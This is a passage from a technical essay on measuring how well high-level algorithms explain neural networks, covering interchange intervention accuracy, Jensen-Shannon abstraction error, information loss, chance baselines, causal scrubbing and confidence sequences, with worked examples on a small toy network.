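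Pîslar and colleagues describe IIA as an instance of a general recipe from *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues. The recipe needs a measure of similarity between states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that combines the results. For IIA, two states count as similar if their outputs match, and the statistic is the mean.

### Errors that add up

Researchers sometimes simplify in steps, from a network to a detailed algorithm and from there to a simpler one. It would be convenient if the errors of the two steps put a limit on the total error. Eigil Rischel proposed a measure with this property in 2020. Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues (2023), in *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions*, used it to relate experiments on battery manufacturing from laboratories in France and the UK. For a set of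 causes X and a set of effects Y in the high-level model, the error is

E(X, Y) = JS( α_Y ∘ μ, ν ∘ α_X )

Intervening on the causes produces a distribution of effects, written μ for the low-level model and ν for the high-level model. The maps α_X and α_Y translate causes and effects into high-level terms. The overall error is the largest E(X, Y) over all choices of causes X and effects Y.

JS is the Jensen-Shannon distance. If m is the average of two distributions p and q, then

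JS(p, q) = √( ½·KL(p, m) + ½·KL(q, m) ), where KL(p, m) = Σ p·ln(p/m)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is a common measure of how much two distributions differ, but it doesn't add up properly. Suppose three models give an event probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.05:

| Measure | 0.5 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.5 to 0.05 directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| JS | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

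The KL divergence across two small steps can be more than twice the sum of the steps, whereas the JS distance never exceeds that sum. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021), by Rischel and Sebastian Weichwald, considers other distances with the same property.

Average error rates add up too, if experimenters test both steps on the same interventions. Two steps that each fail on 5% of interventions can together fail on at most 10%. If the experimenters test the second step on a different mix of interventions, this limit no longer applies.

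Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023) point out in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* that small errors for the effect of X on Y and of Y on Z don't limit the error for the effect of X on Z. An experimenter therefore can't replace a joint test of several variables with separate tests of each.

Comparing distributions can also hide failures on individual inputs. If an experimenter sets H1 to 0 on all sixteen inputs, the network answers 1 on half of them, and so does the circuit with B1 set to 1. The JS distance is therefore 0, although their answers differ on a quarter of the inputs. If the experimenter also fixes B2 at 1, the circuit always answers 1 and the network answers 1 on three quarters of the inputs, which gives a distance of 0.31. Fixing the inputs as well gives the maximum distance, 0.83, for any input that starts with (0, 1). Rischel's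 overall error would include this last case, but someone who tested only interventions on B1 would find no error.

### Why zero error can be worthless

Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas imagine a laboratory that wants a simpler version of its model of smoking and lung cancer. A version with two variables, smoking and health, has a consistency error of about 0.385 on Rischel's measure. A version with a single trivial variable has an error of zero, because it makes no predictions that could be wrong. Merging the XNOR circuit's two answers into one value, "some answer", would also give an error of zero, because every prediction would be correct.

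They therefore propose measuring information loss as well:

E_loss(X, Y) = JS( μ, α_Y⁺ ∘ ν ∘ α_X )

The map α_Y⁺ translates the high-level result back into low-level terms, dividing each high-level value's probability equally among the low-level values it could stand for. If the two answers are merged, translating back gives each a probability of one half, while the network's answer is certain, so the loss is 0.46 instead of 0. Information loss is never smaller than the consistency error. Two other measures cover experiments that start from an intervention on the high-level model.

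Different measures can favour different abstractions. In a simulation, the same researchers chose one abstraction for its consistency and another for its low information loss. The first was better at reproducing a summary measure of health. But when they used the abstractions to replace part of a detailed model that predicts car accidents, the second was better:

| Source of the prediction | Accident probability, no smoking | Accident probability, smoking |
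|---|---|---|
| Detailed model | 0.679 | 0.766 |
| Abstraction chosen for consistency | 0.256 | 0.341 |
| Abstraction chosen for low information loss | 0.427 | 0.680 |

Trivial models also occur in interpretability. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, then tested several algorithms in each layer. One algorithm, whose only intermediate variable held the complete sum, had perfect IIA in every layer. Anything that carries the effect of the whole input can play the role of that variable, so this algorithm does not show how the network adds.

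A useful abstraction has to leave out detail while keeping the distinctions someone needs for a particular purpose. Low information loss isn't enough either, because an exact copy of the network loses no information but leaves out no detail.

### What doing nothing scores

If an experimenter patches nothing in the thirteen-unit network, the IIA for B1 is 50%. The circuit predicts a changed answer only for the half of the pairs in which the base and source differ in B1. For the other half, it predicts the original answer, which the unpatched network gives.

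A simple correction subtracts this baseline b and rescales the result so that a perfect mapping still scores 1:

corrected score = (IIA − b) / (1 − b)

For H1 this gives (0.6875 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.375. K3 scores 0.25, and a unit with no influence scores 0. Swapping H1 gives the expected answer in 50% of the pairs where the answer should change and 87.5% of the pairs where it should stay the same. Doing nothing gives the expected answer in 0% and 100% of these pairs, respectively.

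The correction greatly widens the gap between the successful and rejected models in the price comparison experiment on Alpaca. The successful left boundary model scored 0.90 against about 0.50 for a random rotation, so its corrected score is about 0.80. The rejected bracket identity model scored 0.72 against about 0.60, so its corrected score is only about 0.30.

No single baseline is correct. Making no intervention shows how many pairs are uninformative, and always giving the most common answer shows how far an unbalanced task can inflate the score. Running the same search on an untrained network shows how much of the score could come from a flexible map.

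Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, has a baseline built into its usual score. The experimenter replaces each activation with its value on another input that should be equivalent according to the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before. The score is the share of the loss recovered, where "loss" is a measure of how badly the network does:

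recovered loss = (random loss − scrubbed loss) / (random loss − original loss)

The random loss is the loss the network would have if its outputs were shuffled between inputs. To test the hypothesis that H1 carries B1 and that H2 is irrelevant, an experimenter would replace H1 with its value on a random input that has the same B1, and H2 with its value on any random input. H3 and H4 would both take their values from a single input with the same B2. The network then gives wrong answers 5/16 of the time. It originally made no mistakes, and shuffled answers would be wrong half the time, so the recovered loss is (1/2 − 5/16) / (1/2) = 0.375.

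This equals the corrected IIA because both experiments combine H1 from one input with H2 from an unrelated one, and test whether the network behaves as though B1 had the value that H1 was supposed to carry. The two scores usually differ because causal scrubbing tends to use a graded loss instead of counting wrong answers. It also averages over inputs, so improvements on some inputs can hide damage on others.

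### The same mapping on fewer inputs

If we remove the four inputs whose first pair is (0, 1), twelve inputs remain, and swapping H1 succeeds on all 144 pairs of a base and a source. The IIA rises from 68.75% to 100%, although neither the network nor the mapping has changed. Making no swap would score only 56%, so correcting for chance doesn't reveal the problem.

H2 is always zero on the remaining inputs, so H1 is enough to control the first comparison there. But the perfect score is not evidence about the whole task, because only two of the seven combinations of first pairs that include (0, 1) agree with the circuit.

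*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a more serious case, in which a model has two inputs that are always equal. Only the first affects the output, but a high-level model that treats the second as the cause still counts as a valid abstraction under the post's definition. If the inputs could differ, the high-level model would make wrong predictions. The author concludes that causal abstraction can misrepresent how a model works even on inputs where the high-level model predicts correctly.

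One commenter replies that explanations should come with conditions, in this case that the two inputs are equal. The author agrees that this condition would make the predictions correct, but not that it would make the explanation good. The author seems right, because the high-level model still gets the cause wrong. But the puzzle also arises because the definition tests interventions on intermediate variables rather than on individual inputs. If an experimenter copied only the second input from one ordinary case to another, the output wouldn't change, and the mistake would be obvious. So part of the remedy is to test more interventions as well as more inputs.

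An abstraction's score also depends on the strength of the interventions. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) compared a network that recognizes handwritten digits with a smaller version that kept the 256 units, out of 512 in a layer, whose activations varied most. Each test swapped a random selection of these units between two images. The two networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

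The choice of interventions can even determine which abstraction seems best. In another simulation by Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, the abstraction that did best over a broad set of interventions predicted the effect of environment on lung cancer less accurately than one chosen with a narrower set, because it was a compromise between many questions.

### Abstractions for some of the inputs

A researcher can respond to an imperfect score by claiming less. Geiger and colleagues did this in their study of BERT by looking for the largest set of examples on which every swap worked. Pîslar and colleagues consider that too rigid, since one failed swap keeps two examples out of the same set. They instead let the researcher choose a minimum accuracy and use different algorithms for different inputs.

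Their method works as follows:

1. For each algorithm, run the swaps between every pair of inputs and record how many of the two directions succeed.
2. Rank the inputs by how well they do with that algorithm, and add them to a group for as long as its IIA stays at or above the chosen minimum.
3. Assign the largest group to its algorithm, remove those inputs, and repeat.
4. Assign any remaining inputs to the trivial model.

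They call the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model the strength of the explanation. An explanation can always reach perfect IIA if every input is assigned to the trivial model, but its strength is then zero, so the two numbers should be reported together. For H1 and B1, requiring perfect IIA leaves a strength of 75%, because the inputs that start with (0, 1) must be assigned to the trivial model.

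On the addition task, combining algorithms gave stronger explanations of one of GPT-2's middle layers when the minimum accuracy was 90% or more. A second task, evaluating short logical expressions, had only 64 possible inputs. One combination covered 88% of them with perfect accuracy, while each of its algorithms alone covered less than half. At a minimum of 80%, every algorithm covered all of the inputs. But 80% may not be a demanding standard, because the answers are only true or false and an intervention that changed nothing could score well.

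The results are consistent with a layer being at different stages of a calculation for different inputs. But the researchers assign inputs to algorithms using the same swaps that they score, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the groups to the results. The explanation also can't predict results for new inputs without a rule for which algorithm applies to them.

The thirteen-unit network shows that a combined explanation can leave some swaps untested. H1 carries the first comparison perfectly when X2 is 0, and H2 does when X2 is 1. Combining these two claims gives an explanation with perfect accuracy and full strength. It is a reasonable description of the network, with a simple rule for choosing between the units. But each group's score includes only swaps within that group, so swaps between inputs with different values of X2 are never tested. The ordinary mapping of B1 to H1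 and H2 together also covers those swaps, so it is the stronger claim.

### How many swaps are enough

Experimenters usually estimate IIA from a sample. Asiaee's approach begins by stating exactly what the sample is supposed to estimate: the average of a score between 0 and 1, over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. If the experimenter decides on n tests in advance, a standard result known as Hoeffding's inequality says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate differs from the true average by no more than

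√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, this is 4.3 percentage points. Getting within one point would take about 18,400 tests.

However, people often look at results as they come in and stop when the score seems good enough. This makes the ordinary interval unreliable, because each look is another chance to stop on a lucky result. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every sample size at once. A simple version replaces δ in the formula with 6δ/(π²n²). These smaller values add up to δ over all sample sizes, so the total chance of an error is still at most δ. At 1,000 tests the margin is 9.5 points, more than twice as wide.

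More refined sequences need fewer tests when the results vary little. For the digit network with 256 of its units and a 10% swap probability, the refined version needed 64 tests to establish an accuracy of at least 90%, while the simple version needed 1,141.

Experimenters may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. In the H1 example, they might notice that most failures come from sources starting with (0, 1) and use those sources half of the time instead of a quarter. The raw IIA would then fall from 69% to 54%. To correct this, they can weight each result by its intended probability divided by its actual probability. Results from (0, 1) get a weight of 1/2, the others get 3/2, and the average error returns to 5/16. Asiaee keeps these weights from growing too large by always drawing some of the tests from the original distribution. The guarantee still holds if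 experimenters adjust the sampling based on earlier results, as long as they make each choice before seeing the next result.

This makes it safe to search for failures, but searching isn't necessarily faster than ordinary random sampling. Asiaee compared the methods on two tasks, with five runs each. To show that a poor abstraction was below 70% accuracy, random sampling took a median of 88 tests, and a method that learned from earlier failures took 118. To show that a good abstraction was above 90%, random sampling took a median of 1,217 tests, and the method that learned from failures took 3,800.

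In a search over many mappings, the best candidate's score will probably be partly due to luck. One remedy is to divide δ by the number of candidates. Another is to choose the mapping on one set of data and score it on a new one.

Asiaee says that the method addresses how to estimate a quantity reliably, not whether the abstraction captures the causal structure of interest. With enough tests, an experimenter could become almost certain that H1's IIA is close to 69% on all the inputs, and close to 100% when those that start with (0, 1) are excluded, but neither result would show that the mapping is right.

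### Whether any score justifies "implements"

Even a perfect IIA doesn't justify the claim by itself, because it can come from a trivial model, a narrow range of inputs, weak interventions or a map that computes the algorithm itself. A low score doesn't rule out the algorithm either, because the researcher may have tested the wrong part of the network.

Averages also hide the pattern of failures, which is often more informative than their number. Swaps of H1 never fail when the source starts with (1, 0), and fail three quarters of the time when it starts with (0, 1). This regularity suggests that the mapping is missing something, and here adding H2 repairs it completely. If the same number of failures were scattered across all sources, we would have less reason to expect a simple repair. An accuracy of 70% is therefore compatible with both possibilities in Pîslar and colleagues' question,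 and researchers have to look at which swaps fail.

Dismissing every inexact abstraction would be too strict. Beckers and colleagues point out that the ideal gas law is very useful even though real gases don't follow it exactly. But its users can say how large its errors are and when they become serious. Similarly, it seems best to say that a network "implements" an algorithm only when the two agree exactly over a stated range of inputs and interventions, and otherwise to say that the algorithm approximates the network, with a stated error.

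How much error is acceptable depends on what the explanation is for. An average score may be enough for predicting typical behaviour, but anyone relying on the mapping to prevent a rare failure needs to know the worst case. A mapping with an IIA of 99% can still fail on every input relevant to that failure.

Asiaee recommends that researchers state the distributions of inputs and interventions, the score they average, a confidence sequence, any adaptive sampling and any correction for multiple comparisons. For IIA, a fuller report would include:

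- which inputs the experimenters used, and which they excluded (for example, those the network gets wrong)
- which variables they swapped, alone or together, and how often the swap should have changed the answer
- the score for doing nothing, and for the same search on an untrained network
- separate scores for swaps that should and shouldn't change the answer, and for the worst intervention
- the network's ordinary accuracy on the task
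- what share of inputs the explanation covers without falling back on a trivial model
- how many algorithms, locations and maps they tried, and whether the final score comes from new data
- the margin of error, and whether they fixed the number of tests in advance
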